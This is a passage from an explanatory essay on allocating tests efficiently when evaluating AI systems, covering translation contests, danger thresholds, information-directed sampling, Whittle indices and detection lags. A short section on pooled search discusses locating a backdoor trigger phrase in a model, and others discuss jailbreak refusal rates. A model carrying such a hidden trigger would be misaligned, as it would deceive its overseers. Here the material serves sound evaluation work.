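The successive rejects algorithm drops the worst remaining system after each phase of testing. The upper confidence bound algorithm scores each system by its average rating plus a bonus for having few ratings, then tests the system with the highest score.

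When the goal was to order the top systems correctly, sampling by 1/rank cut the weighted share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.8% to about 2.5%. This matched a greedy method that used the true ranking to choose each next rating, so a more complex rule may gain little on these data. However, the measure gives most weight to the systems that are sampled most under this rule. When all pairs counted equally, uniform allocation did slightly better.

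The last column matters more for safety, where the evaluator may be looking for the worst model. Reversing the 1/rank rule raised agreement only from 0.920 to 0.922, probably because the leading translation systems were bunched near the top of the scale, so the weak ones were easier to tell apart without extra ratings. Adaptive testing is therefore unlikely to save much if the most dangerous models already stand out.

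The replays also limit how far a rule can concentrate its ratings, because no system can have more ratings than there are items. In an average campaign, sampling by 1/rank would run out of items for the top-ranked system once the budget passed about 22% of the full number of ratings. The advantage of 1/rank over uniform allocation was larger in simulated contests with 50 systems and 500 items, where agreement was 0.97 to 0.98 for 1/rank and 0.92 to 0.94 for uniform allocation.

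### Starting with the easy items

Adaptive allocation can do worse than uniform allocation if the items are not in random order. Suppose the first half of the items is easy and the second half is hard. System A averages 95 on the easy half and 75 on the hard half, and system B would average 90 and 70. If the allocation rule tests A on everything and B only on the easy half, A's average is 85 and B's is 90, so B appears better even though it is worse on both halves.

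When Zouhar and colleagues ordered the items from easy to hard, agreement fell to 0.849 for sampling by 1/rank and 0.803 for confusion minimisation, compared with 0.873 for uniform allocation. Their correction assumes that each score is the system's quality plus the item's difficulty plus noise. They estimate quality and difficulty from the ratings collected so far, predict the missing ratings, and compare all systems on the full set of items. In the example, A scored 20 points lower on the hard half than on the easy half, so B's predicted average is 80 and A is ahead again.

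With the correction, agreement for sampling by 1/rank recovered to 0.903, still lower than with random order because easy items do less to separate the systems. The correction is more useful for putting hard items first. When the researchers also favoured items that take less time to rate, agreement reached 0.962. Uniform allocation reached 0.942 with the same ordering, so much of the improvement came from choosing better items and didn't require choosing systems adaptively.

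The additive assumption, like the fitted correlations in item response theory, can lead to wrong predictions. For example, it would predict too high a score for a system that does well on easy items and unusually badly on hard ones.

### The 2026 contest and the objections

WMT adopted the approach for its 2026 contest. In earlier years the organisers used automatic scores to drop weak systems before human evaluation. In the task description for the *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation* (2026), they promised human ratings for every system except broken outliers, using dynamic sampling. This would sample weaker systems progressively less often (WMT26, 2026).

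Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, analysed the ratings that the organisers released: 102,060 items from 23 campaigns, covering 48 systems and 383 annotators. These ratings cannot confirm the savings found in the replays, because a contest that skips ratings leaves no complete ranking to check against. They do show that rankings can differ depending on how scores are averaged, which better allocation would not change. Kanojia and colleagues' own entry placed 13th of 44 when they averaged over text segments and 20th when they averaged within documents first. That difference was larger than the noise from resampling the segments, which kept the entry between 11th and 15th in 95% of cases.

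Dynamic sampling may cause annotators' standards to drift, because they see better translations as weak systems drop out and may mark them more harshly. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge the risk and leave it to the design of the rating procedure. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure that shows several translations of the same text together, with a description for each range of scores. Showing three at once cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average disagreement between annotators from 20 to 17 points. A stronger system on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points on average. That is small compared with most differences between systems, but the top two there were only 0.1 to 0.8 points apart. Random grouping spreads the effect across systems. The experiment did not measure drift over a campaign in which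 the mix of systems changes.

Unequal sampling could also invite gaming. Singh and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that companies can exploit it on live leaderboards by testing privately. Zouhar and colleagues reply that public contests must be fully transparent about how they allocate ratings. A single deadline and a limit on entries also help. For example, Kanojia and colleagues submitted seven systems to WMT26, but only their primary one received human ratings.

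Teams near the bottom have a different complaint, because their scores are less precise. Under 1/rank sampling with 15 systems, the last one gets about 30% of the ratings it would get under uniform allocation, so its standard error is 1.8 times as large. Every system still has some chance of selection at each step, so the whole ranking would eventually be right with unlimited ratings, but that doesn't help a team that needs an accurate score this year. Zouhar and colleagues advise organisers to decide which ranks matter before setting the weights.

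### Finding every model above a danger threshold

A regulator may need to know which models exceed a danger threshold, not which one is worst. The relevant gap is then each model's distance from the threshold. No model serves as the standard of comparison for the others, so none needs an extra share. The same large-budget argument gives

Nᵢ ∝ (σᵢ / |μᵢ − threshold|)²,

where μᵢ is the model's true rate of harmful answers. Take four models and a threshold of 5%. For a rate p, the noise variance of one answer is p(1 − p), and the two goals divide the budget very differently:

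| True rate of harmful answers | Share of tests to find the worst model | Share of tests to classify every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 4% | 12% | 69% |
| 7% | 31% | 29% |
| 20% | 55% | 1% |

The most dangerous model receives over half of the tests when the aim is to identify it, and almost none when the aim is to classify all four models.

These shares come from a formula for large budgets, and it would be a mistake to follow them too closely with a small one. Out of 1,000 tests, the 1% model would get 11. Even if all 11 answers were safe, its rate of harmful answers could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes at least 59 safe answers in a row, so each model that the evaluator hopes to clear needs at least that many tests before the evaluator uses the formula to divide the rest.

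The choice of items also matters more when a model is judged against a fixed threshold. When two systems translate the same texts, the difficulty of the texts cancels out. With a threshold it doesn't, so unusually hard prompts would put safe models over the threshold and easy ones would clear dangerous models.

A model very close to the threshold can use up any budget. The evaluator would need about 2,700 tests of the 4% model alone to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is below 5%. With Bechhofer's indifference zone, the evaluator can decide in advance not to try to separate models between, say, 4% and 6%, and to require the same safeguards for all of them as for the models above the threshold.

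## Searching for a rare failure among many prompts: information-directed sampling

The rules for the translation contest give most ratings to systems that might win, so they can miss an option that cannot win but would reveal the winner if tested. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an extreme example. Of the options numbered 1 to K, one pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An extra option 0 pays 1 divided by twice the winner's number. It never pays more than 0.5, so it is never the best option, but trying it once identifies the winner. For example, a payment of 0.05 means that option 10 is the winner. The scan of box A, which Weitzman's rule never opened, was a test of the same kind.

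Russo and Van Roy proposed information-directed sampling in that paper and published it in full in 2018. The method gives such tests credit for what they reveal about other options. It is a heuristic for problems that Gittins's theorem doesn't cover. Scully and Terenin recall that Tor Lattimore called the theorem's setting the "miraculous case" in a course on the method, because the optimal policy is out of reach in more general problems.

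### Testing only possible winners

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, takes a random draw from the posterior and tests the option that is best in that draw, so each option's chance of being tested equals its current probability of being the best. Upper-confidence rules instead test the option with the highest plausible value.

Both approaches avoid testing options that are clearly worse, and both do well when options are unrelated. But neither ever tries option 0, because it has no chance of being the best. They work through the other options one by one, which takes about 50 tries on average if there are 100. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) makes the same point about Thompson sampling, that it never takes an action it expects to be worse just to learn something.

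### The information ratio

To give credit for indirect evidence, the evaluator needs a measure of uncertainty about which option is best. The usual one is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that option i is the best. Entropy is 0 when the answer is certain and 10 bits when 1,024 options are equally likely, which is the number of evenly split yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one. The information gain of a test, g, is the amount by which its result is expected to reduce this entropy. Its technical name is the mutual information between the best option and the result.

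A test can have a positive information gain even if no single result would change the decision. The release test that was right 60% of the time had a one-step value of 0, but its information gain is 0.019 bits, out of an initial uncertainty of 0.72 bits.

Information-directed sampling weighs this gain against the regret of the test, Δ, meaning how far the tested option is expected to fall short of the best one. It chooses the probabilities π of testing each option that minimise the information ratio

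Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π).

Suppose option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds 75% of the time with probability 0.2, and otherwise 25% of the time. The expected regret is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for using A and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for using B. Using A reveals nothing, because its success rate is already known, while using B provides 0.12 bits. If the evaluator uses B with probability q, the ratio is

(0.05 + 0.15q)² / 0.12q,

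which is lowest at q = 1/3. The evaluator therefore tries B a third of the time until the belief changes. The knowledge gradient would never try it, because even after a success B's expected rate would be only 46%.

The randomness matters because a fixed rule that picks A under this belief learns nothing, so the belief never changes and the rule picks A forever. Russo and Van Roy proved that the evaluator never needs to randomise between more than two options, however many there are. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, studied a similar choice between a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias. They found that total regret grew only with the logarithm of the time horizon, in line with the classical lower bounds.

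### One failing prompt among 1,024

The method's advantage is largest when one test can cover many possibilities. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 prompts makes a model fail, and each prompt is equally likely to be the one that does. The evaluator can test any pool of k prompts and sees the average result, which is 1/k if the pool contains the failing prompt and 0 otherwise. The evaluator wants results as high as possible, so the best action is to test the failing prompt alone.

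Thompson sampling and upper-confidence rules consider only actions that might be the best, which here means testing a single prompt. So they check prompts one at a time and need about 512 tests on average.

Every pool has the same expected result. A pool of k prompts contains the failing one with probability k/1,024 and then returns 1/k, so the average is always 1/1,024. Pools therefore have equal regret and differ only in how much they reveal:

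| Prompts in the pool | Chance that it contains the failing prompt | Information gain (bits) | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 89 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 512 | 50% | 1 | 1.0 |

Information-directed sampling first tests a pool of 512 of the 1,024 prompts, which rules out half of them whatever the result. It keeps halving the remaining set and finds the failing prompt in 10 tests. Its total regret is about 9, compared with about 512 for testing prompts one at a time.

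Russo and Van Roy also add a safe option that always returns 0.5, and show that the knowledge gradient then searches as slowly as Thompson sampling. Only a successful test of a single prompt could immediately reveal an option better than 0.5, so the one-step value of testing any larger pool is zero. KG(\*) does no better, because repeating an error-free test gives no new information.

### What pooling assumes

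A real search would rarely take only 10 tests. If each prompt in a pool needs its own model run, halving takes 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 runs, about twice the average for checking prompts one by one. Pooling saves runs only if a single run can test many possibilities. An evaluator looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, might paste 512 candidate phrases into one prompt, but this works only if the phrase still sets off the behaviour when it appears among 511 others.

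Noise is also a problem because pooling dilutes the signal. Suppose each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A failing prompt tested alone returns 1, so the noise hardly matters. In a pool of 512, the same prompt raises the reading by only 0.002, and the evaluator needs about 280 readings to tell with 95% accuracy whether the pool contains a failing prompt. Pools of ten work much better because a failure raises the reading by 0.1, ten times the noise, and the search takes about 55 tests on average. Information-directed sampling would itself switch to smaller pools, since noise lowers the information gain it calculates for large ones.

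Some pooled tests give a yes-or-no answer whose accuracy does not fall as the pool grows. If the answer is right 90% of the time, each halving provides 0.53 bits instead of 1, and gaining 10 bits takes at least 19 tests on average. If it is right only 60% of the time, the minimum rises to about 340 tests, and pooling loses most of its advantage.

### What the guarantee covers

Russo and Van Roy's main theorem limits the total expected regret after T tests:

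expected regret ≤ √(Ψ̄ × H × T),

where Ψ̄ is the average information ratio and H is the initial entropy. By definition, the regret of each test is the square root of its information ratio times its information gain. All the gains together cannot exceed H, because there is no more uncertainty to remove. For a constant ratio, total regret is largest when the information arrives evenly, H/T per test, and adding up T equal terms gives the formula.

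The limit can be far above the actual regret. For the 1,024 prompts and 1,000 tests it is about 100, whereas the actual regret is 9. Nor do the general bounds in the paper favour the new method over Thompson sampling: Russo and Van Roy derived them by bounding Thompson sampling's ratio, which is never lower. The evidence that information-directed sampling does better comes from worked examples such as the pooled search, and from simulations. The table gives average total regret in three simulated problems, the first two with ten unrelated options:

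| Method | Success-or-failure results | Normally distributed results | Related options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayesian upper-confidence rule | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| KG(\*) | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

Information-directed sampling beat Thompson sampling in all three, but KG(\*) was about as good or better. KG(\*) had an advantage because it was given the number of tests in advance. In ordinary problems like these, an evaluator gains much less from information-directed sampling than in the pooled search.

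The theorem also concerns regret during testing, which an evaluator may not care about. When the decision comes only at the end, Russo and Van Roy suggest always picking the test with the largest information gain, and they prove a similar limit on the loss from the final choice. Neither version includes a rule for when to stop testing. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) notes that the usual regret objective differs from the objective of testing until reaching a fixed confidence.

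### Computing the ratio

Information-directed sampling takes more computation than Thompson sampling, which needs only one draw from the posterior per decision. It has to calculate how each possible result of each test would change the probability that each option is best, and the work grows roughly with the square of the number of options. With 70 options, Russo and Van Roy's program took 0.19 seconds per decision, compared with 0.00003 seconds for Thompson sampling. That would be too slow for some web services, but it is negligible when each test is an agent run that lasts an hour.

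The number of possible tests is a more serious obstacle. The 1,024 prompts form about 10³⁰⁸ different pools, and the halving rule is easy to find only because the prompts are interchangeable. If some prompts were more likely to fail than others, or several could fail at once, the evaluator would have to search for a good pool without scoring every possible pool.

Approximations make the calculation easier. Russo and Van Roy replace the information gain with a variance, which measures how much a test's expected result depends on which option is best. In their success-or-failure simulation, this made almost no difference to regret. Kobiela and Gutmann (2026), in *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design*, do the heavy computation before the experiment by training neural networks on simulated histories. The networks can then estimate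 which design is best as soon as a result arrives. They demonstrate this on two design problems in synthetic biology. The approach requires a simulator that resembles the real system, which an evaluator of a new AI model may not have.

A variance measure also works at the scale of language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a model on choices between pairs of responses. For each prompt, they generated 16 responses and asked for a choice between the pair that an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed about most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched a standard one that used 200,000. Another AI model simulated human raters to make the choices, and part of the gain came from updating the trained model while collecting data. The study concerns training rather than testing, and its selection rule has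 no regret term, so it supports seeking informative comparisons more than it supports the ratio itself.

### Information and stakes

Russo and Van Roy accept that learning more about a model's parameters need not improve any decision, which is a common objection to information measures. In their example, a shop can show a customer any selection of products and does best to show them all. If the shop sought information about the customer's tastes, it would hide the favourite product to find out which comes second, then hide both to find the third. Information-directed sampling counts only information about the best action, which the shop already knows, so the shop would show everything from the start.

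The regret term is meant to account for how bad a mistake would be, which bits do not measure. In the example with options A and B, the evaluator tried B a third of the time. If B's better rate were 55% instead of 75%, learning B's rate would be much less useful, and the evaluator would try B only about 5% of the time.

This answer works when a test is also a use of the option, as when a doctor treats a patient, but not when tests are harmless and the decision comes later. Suppose a laboratory must allow or block a model's answers on two topics, and on each topic allowing and blocking are equally likely to be right. A mistake causes a loss of 100 on one topic and 1 on the other. A conclusive test of either topic provides 1 bit about the best pair of decisions, and neither test incurs any regret. The information ratio is therefore the same for both, although one test reduces the expected loss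 by 50 and the other by 0.5. An evaluator in this position should rank tests by their value of information, and use information gain only to find useful tests whose one-step value is zero.

Choosing tests by information gain would not have freed the researchers in Liang and Mu's learning trap either, because a study of an instrument's bias, by itself, provides no information about the quantity they wanted to know. The method can build up weak evidence over many tests, but like the knowledge gradient, it looks only one test ahead.

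### Repeated runs on the same prompts

In most evaluations of language models, each prompt needs its own run, and the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide runs among prompts in this setting in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. Like information-directed sampling, which they did not use, their rules choose each test by how much it should reduce uncertainty.

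The goal is to find how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above a threshold, such as 90%. Running each prompt once gives a poor estimate of this number. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, a model passed 17 of 27 questions in a single run, but after repeated runs the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was 6.

Let γ be the current probability that a prompt's pass rate is below the threshold. If prompts are independent, the variance of the number of prompts below the threshold is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over all prompts. The greedy rule is to run the prompt expected to reduce this sum most. With a threshold of 90% and a uniform prior, one more run of a prompt that has passed all nine of its runs is expected to reduce the variance by 0.012. The expected reduction is 0.003 for a prompt that has passed four of five runs, and practically zero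 for one that has failed all five.

Their version of Thompson sampling draws a pass rate for each prompt from the posterior and predicts these reductions from the draws rather than the averages. Ordinary Thompson sampling would instead test the prompt with the highest draw.

Kher and colleagues compared both rules with round-robin, a form of uniform allocation that cycles through the prompts, by replaying stored runs 1,000 times. The table shows how many runs per prompt, on average, the greedy rule needed to match round-robin's final error in estimating the count:

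| Benchmark | What counts as a pass | Prompts | Threshold | Round-robin | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Correct answer | 27 | 90% | 15 | 9 |
| ALFWorld | Simulated household task completed | 15 | 90% | 15 | 8 |
| MT-Bench | Judge prefers one model's answer to another's | 80 | 75% | 50 | 26 |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful request refused | 100 | 95% | 50 | 50 |

The greedy rule needed about 8 runs per prompt to bring the average error on GAIA down to half a question, while round-robin needed about 14. The Thompson version usually fell between them. At one budget on ALFWorld, the average errors were 0.13 for greedy, 0.25 for Thompson and 0.38 for round-robin. Random draws add little here because the greedy rule already aims to reduce uncertainty.

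These savings are real, but their size depends on what the error is measured against. The errors here are distances from the estimate that all the stored runs would give. By this measure, round-robin's error on GAIA at 10 runs per prompt was 3.4 times the greedy rule's. It was only 1.1 times as large when Kher and colleagues instead measured error against the number of prompts whose observed pass rate was above the threshold. That number is itself noisy because it is based on 20 runs per prompt.

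JailbreakBench is the closest of the four to a search for a rare failure, and the greedy rule saved no runs on it. The model refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests almost every time. Confirming that a refusal rate is above 95% takes many runs, so the rule kept selecting prompts that had already passed. When the threshold was 80% or lower, the rule saved 54–84% of the runs.

At the 95% threshold, the greedy rule had tried only 26 of the 100 prompts after 100 runs, and it took 400 runs to try them all. Yet there was a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the harmful requests less than 2% of the time. Round-robin would have run that prompt within the first 100 runs and almost certainly seen it fail. The greedy rule would probably not have reached it, because its target was the number of reliable prompts, and a single bad prompt changes that number by only one. An evaluator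 looking for the worst prompt should therefore run every prompt at least once before allocating the remaining runs adaptively. One run per prompt is not enough to find failures that appear only once in many runs, which need more repeats. AISI's optstop has a separate safeguard for rare successes.

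## Tracking quantities that change while unobserved: a maternal health programme and Whittle indices

The methods described so far, including the Gittins index, assume that a quantity stays the same while nobody tests it. AI risk quantities often change between tests, for example when users find a new way around a safeguard or start relying on the model for medical advice. Old results then become less informative over time, so the evaluator has to decide which quantities to test again.

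Peter Whittle studied this kind of problem in 1988 and called the arms restless. Every arm can change state in each period, whether or not anyone attends to it, and attention alters the probability of each change. The decision-maker can attend to only m of the N arms at a time.

### A payment for leaving an arm alone

Suppose a charity sends recorded health messages to women by phone, and its staff can call a few of them each week to encourage them to listen. Two of the women are not currently listening. Woman A has a 50% chance of listening next week without a call and a 90% chance with one. After any week in which she listens, her chance of listening the next week is 50%. Woman B never starts listening again without a call, and a call gives her a 30% chance of starting. Once she is listening, she has a 90% chance of continuing each week. Calls have no effect on a woman who is already listening.

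Calling B adds more listening than calling A. The call raises B's chance of listening next week by 0.3, and once she starts she listens for ten weeks on average, so the call adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 weeks of listening on average. A call to A raises her chance by 0.4, but the gain lasts only a week, so it adds 0.4 weeks. A myopic planner would still call A, because 0.4 is the larger gain for next week.

Whittle's index gives the same answer. The planner imagines receiving a payment λ for every week in which they leave an arm alone, and the arm's index is the λ that makes calling and not calling equally good. Let a week of listening count as 1. If the planner never calls B, they receive λ a week. If they call B whenever she is not listening, she listens in 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% of weeks, and the planner receives 1 + λ in each of those. The two plans are equal when

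0.75 × (1 + λ) = λ,

so B's index is 3. The same calculation gives A an index of 0.4. Each week, the planner calls the m women with the highest indices.

*Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) explains that the payment comes from Whittle's easier version of the problem, in which the planner must attend to m arms on average instead of exactly m in every period. Attention then has a single price, λ, and the planner can treat each arm separately, attending to it whenever its index is above λ. The value of this easier problem is an upper limit on what any policy can achieve in the real one. For arms that do not change when left alone, the Whittle index equals the Gittins index.

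### What is known about the index policy

The index makes sense only if, as the payment λ rises, the set of states in which it is best to leave an arm alone grows from no states to all of them without ever losing one. Whittle called this property indexability. It can fail because attending to an arm now may move it to a state in which the planner can leave it alone, and collect the payment, for a long time. Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, calls the question of which arms are indexable "somewhat mysterious". Researchers usually have to prove indexability separately for each kind of arm.

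Even when every arm is indexable, the index policy is generally not optimal. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control* (1999) that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe these problems are harder than any in NP. Niño-Mora notes that the restless bandit problem is intractable even if the arms change completely predictably.

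The index policy does well when there are many arms. *On an index policy for restless bandits* (Weber and Weiss, 1990) proves that the reward per arm approaches the upper limit as the number of arms grows and the share receiving attention stays fixed. The proof assumes that the proportions of arms in each state settle to a stable equilibrium. Weber gives a counterexample in which the proportions keep cycling, but the index policy still earns 9.9993 per arm, compared with a limit of 10. This is reassuring for a charity with thousands of clients, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will do well for an evaluator with five risk questions.

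### The trial in India

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Whittle indices could help ARMMAN's staff choose whom to call.

The researchers treated each woman as an arm with two states. She was "engaging" in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "non-engaging" otherwise. The index depends on the probabilities of moving between these states with and without a call, and no woman had been in the programme long enough for the researchers to estimate hers individually. They therefore grouped 4,238 women who had enrolled in 2020 into 40 clusters by their recorded behaviour in weeks without a call. They then used a statistical model to assign each new woman to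 a cluster using details such as her age, education and income. With 40 clusters and two states, they had to compute only 80 indices, which staff could look up each week.

The trial began in April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. The researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups:

| Group | Women | Calls from staff per week | Engagement drops prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 7,667 | None | – |
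| Calls in order of enrolment | 7,668 | About 225 | 101 |
| Calls by Whittle index | 7,668 | About 225 | 622 |

A drop here is a week in which a woman who was engaged at the start of the trial was not engaged. Each group's total is net of weeks of engagement gained by other women. The usual-care group had 1,944 drops. The index group had 32.0% fewer drops than the usual-care group (p = 0.044) and 28.3% fewer than the group called in order of enrolment (p = 0.098). The index and enrolment-order groups each received about 1,575 calls, so each call prevented about 0.4 drops in the index group and 0.06 in the enrolment-order group.

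These percentages agree with the counts. The paper gives a regression coefficient of −0.0068 for the comparison between the two groups that received calls, but this appears to be a misprint, since the counts imply about −0.068. The abstract describes the improvement over both other groups as statistically significant, although the comparison with calls in order of enrolment is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

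It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the index itself. In the first week, all the calls in the index group went to women who were not engaging, compared with 64% in the enrolment-order group. A rule of calling only non-engaging women might have achieved part of the same gain, but the trial had no group to test this. Mate and colleagues did compare the index with a myopic rule in simulations. The myopic rule did worse than choosing at random when some women returned on their own and others might drop out for good, while the index policy did well in all the simulations. The trial measured only whether women listened, so it does not show whether their health improved.

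Later studies used ARMMAN's records to improve on the method. *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022) learns the transition probabilities while the programme is running, and its simulations use data from 7,656 mothers in the earlier field study. *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) found that a different policy, well suited to clustered data, outperformed the Whittle index in simulations of the programme. The index is still used for planning, as in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which selected women by their indices in an experiment with records of 2,100 women from a January 2022 study.

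### Tracking two risk quantities

ARMMAN's system logs how long each woman listens, so ARMMAN can see her state every week and uses calls to try to change it. By contrast, an AI evaluator's test usually leaves the risk unchanged but may be the only way to observe it. The arm's state is then the evaluator's uncertainty about the risk, which grows until the next test.

Suppose an evaluator tracks two risk quantities, one fast and one slow. Their variances grow by 4 and 1 each quarter, and both start at 1. The evaluator can measure one of them each quarter, with a noise variance of 1. If a quantity's variance is p after that quarter's growth, a measurement reduces it to p/(p + 1). The table shows the fast variance followed by the slow one at the end of each quarter:

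| Quarter | Always measure fast | Alternate | Larger immediate reduction | Fast, fast, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83, 2.00 | 0.83, 2.00 | 0.83, 2.00 | 0.83, 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.83, 3.00 | 4.83, 0.75 | 0.83, 3.00 | 0.83, 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.83, 4.00 | 0.90, 1.75 | 0.83, 4.00 | 4.83, 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.83, 5.00 | 4.90, 0.73 | 4.83, 0.83 | 0.90, 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.83, 6.00 | 0.90, 1.73 | 0.90, 1.83 | 0.83, 2.80 |
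| 6 | 0.83, 7.00 | 4.90, 0.73 | 0.83, 2.83 | 4.83, 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.83, 8.00 | 0.90, 1.73 | 0.83, 3.83 | 0.90, 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.83, 9.00 | 4.90, 0.73 | 4.83, 0.83 | 0.83, 2.79 |
| Average total | 6.33 | 4.15 | 4.23 | 3.82 |

Always measuring the fast quantity is the worst plan, because the slow one drifts without limit. The myopic rule, which picks the larger immediate reduction, does slightly worse than strict alternation. Measuring the fast quantity twice and then the slow one beats both. Part of its lead over eight quarters comes from where the cycle happens to end, but its long-run average total is also lower, at 3.98, compared with 4.13 for alternation and 4.30 for the myopic rule.

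In the third quarter, the myopic rule wrongly selects the fast quantity, because measuring it reduces its variance by 4.0, while measuring the slow one would reduce its variance by only 3.2. But the fast quantity regains nearly all of its lost variance within a quarter, while the slow one takes more than three quarters. Compared with measuring the slow quantity, measuring the fast one makes total variance 0.8 lower in the third quarter but 3.0 higher in the fourth.

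The Whittle index takes account of how long a reduction lasts. Here it is easier to imagine a fee for measuring than a payment for not measuring, and the two are equivalent. If the evaluator measures the slow quantity every two quarters, its variances over one cycle eventually add up to 2.46. If the interval is three quarters, they add up to 5.37. With a fee of λ per measurement, the average costs per quarter are equal when

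(2.46 + λ)/2 = (5.37 + λ)/3,

which gives a λ of about 3.4. This is approximately the index of the slow quantity two quarters after its last measurement. The calculation is not exact because it considers only regular intervals. The same method gives the other values:

| Quarters since last measurement | Index, fast quantity | Index, slow quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 3.4 |
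| 3 | 24.2 | 6.4 |

Suppose the evaluator has just measured the slow quantity. The fast quantity has the higher index in the next quarter (12.2 against 1.2) and in the quarter after that (4.1 against 3.4). In the third quarter the slow quantity has the higher index (6.4 against 4.1), so the index policy settles into the fast, fast, slow cycle.

Le Ny, Feron and Dahleh (2008), in *Scheduling Kalman Filters in Continuous Time*, found an exact formula for the version in which the evaluator can switch at any moment. For a quantity that drifts at random with growth rate W, and a noise variance of 1, the index at a low variance v is

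v²/(v + √W).

When two quantities are equally uncertain, the slower one therefore has the higher index. With v = 1, the index is 0.50 for the slow quantity and 0.33 for the fast one.

*Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (Dance and Silander, 2017) gave the first proof that, for measurements at fixed intervals, it is best to measure a single quantity whenever its variance exceeds a threshold. The original application was street parking, where a city has payment data for every street but only a few portable cameras to check them. The paper also proved that the Whittle index exists if later periods count for less than earlier ones. If all periods count equally, the proof is still incomplete, and *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces* (2026) reduces what remains to three mathematical questions.

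### Detection lags on a limited budget

An evaluator who tracks a dangerous capability mainly wants to know when it crosses a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled the delay. In their model, harder tests detect more severe capabilities, and the evaluator's estimate is the most severe one detected so far. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k above the threshold, the chance of having noticed the crossing is

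1 − exp(−k × distance past the threshold).

Suppose the evaluator measures distance in doublings of the task length an AI can complete. With k = 2, the chance of detection is 86% one doubling after the crossing. With k = 0.5, the chance is 39% at that point and reaches 50% after about 1.4 doublings. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and more severe ones, so the evaluator can track steady progress without long lags at the higher thresholds.

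*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) then simulated the effect of budget cuts using METR's data on task lengths. In these data, the length of task that AI can complete doubled roughly every seven months, and the cost of running a task doubled with its length. A full evaluation covered everything from tasks the AI completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. When money was short, the simulated evaluator dropped the longest tasks first. Because cost doubles with length, halving the budget removes only about the last doubling of task length, but these tasks matter most for detecting a new capability.

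Bova compared two ways of estimating capability from test results. One was a success rate that gave harder tasks more weight, extending the usual practice of reporting the share of tasks solved. The other was METR's logistic estimator, which fits a curve of success rate against task length and uses it to find the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. The threshold was 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours of human work.

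With the weighted score, budget cuts produced substantial lags, and often the evaluator had still not detected the crossing by 2030, when the simulated period ended. An AI cannot earn points on tasks the evaluator has dropped, so its score may stay below the threshold however capable it becomes. The reported lag is a median over only the runs in which the evaluator detected the crossing, so it understates how badly the weighted score can fail. The logistic estimator performed well even under large cuts, because it can infer success on long tasks from the pattern on shorter ones. Bova recommends using it more widely where appropriate.

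The simulation also favours the logistic estimator, because Bova generated the AI's results from a logistic curve with a fixed slope, which real results may not follow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and reports that the choice of tasks alone often shifts the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. At one doubling every seven months, that is a timing error of seven months either way. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leaves out models with an estimated length above 16 hours when it fits the trend, following a rule from its source for METR's data. Bova's threshold is more than four doublings beyond that point. The logistic estimator makes good use of a limited budget, but it cannot make up for the lack of tasks long enough to test models near that threshold.

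### New models are jumps

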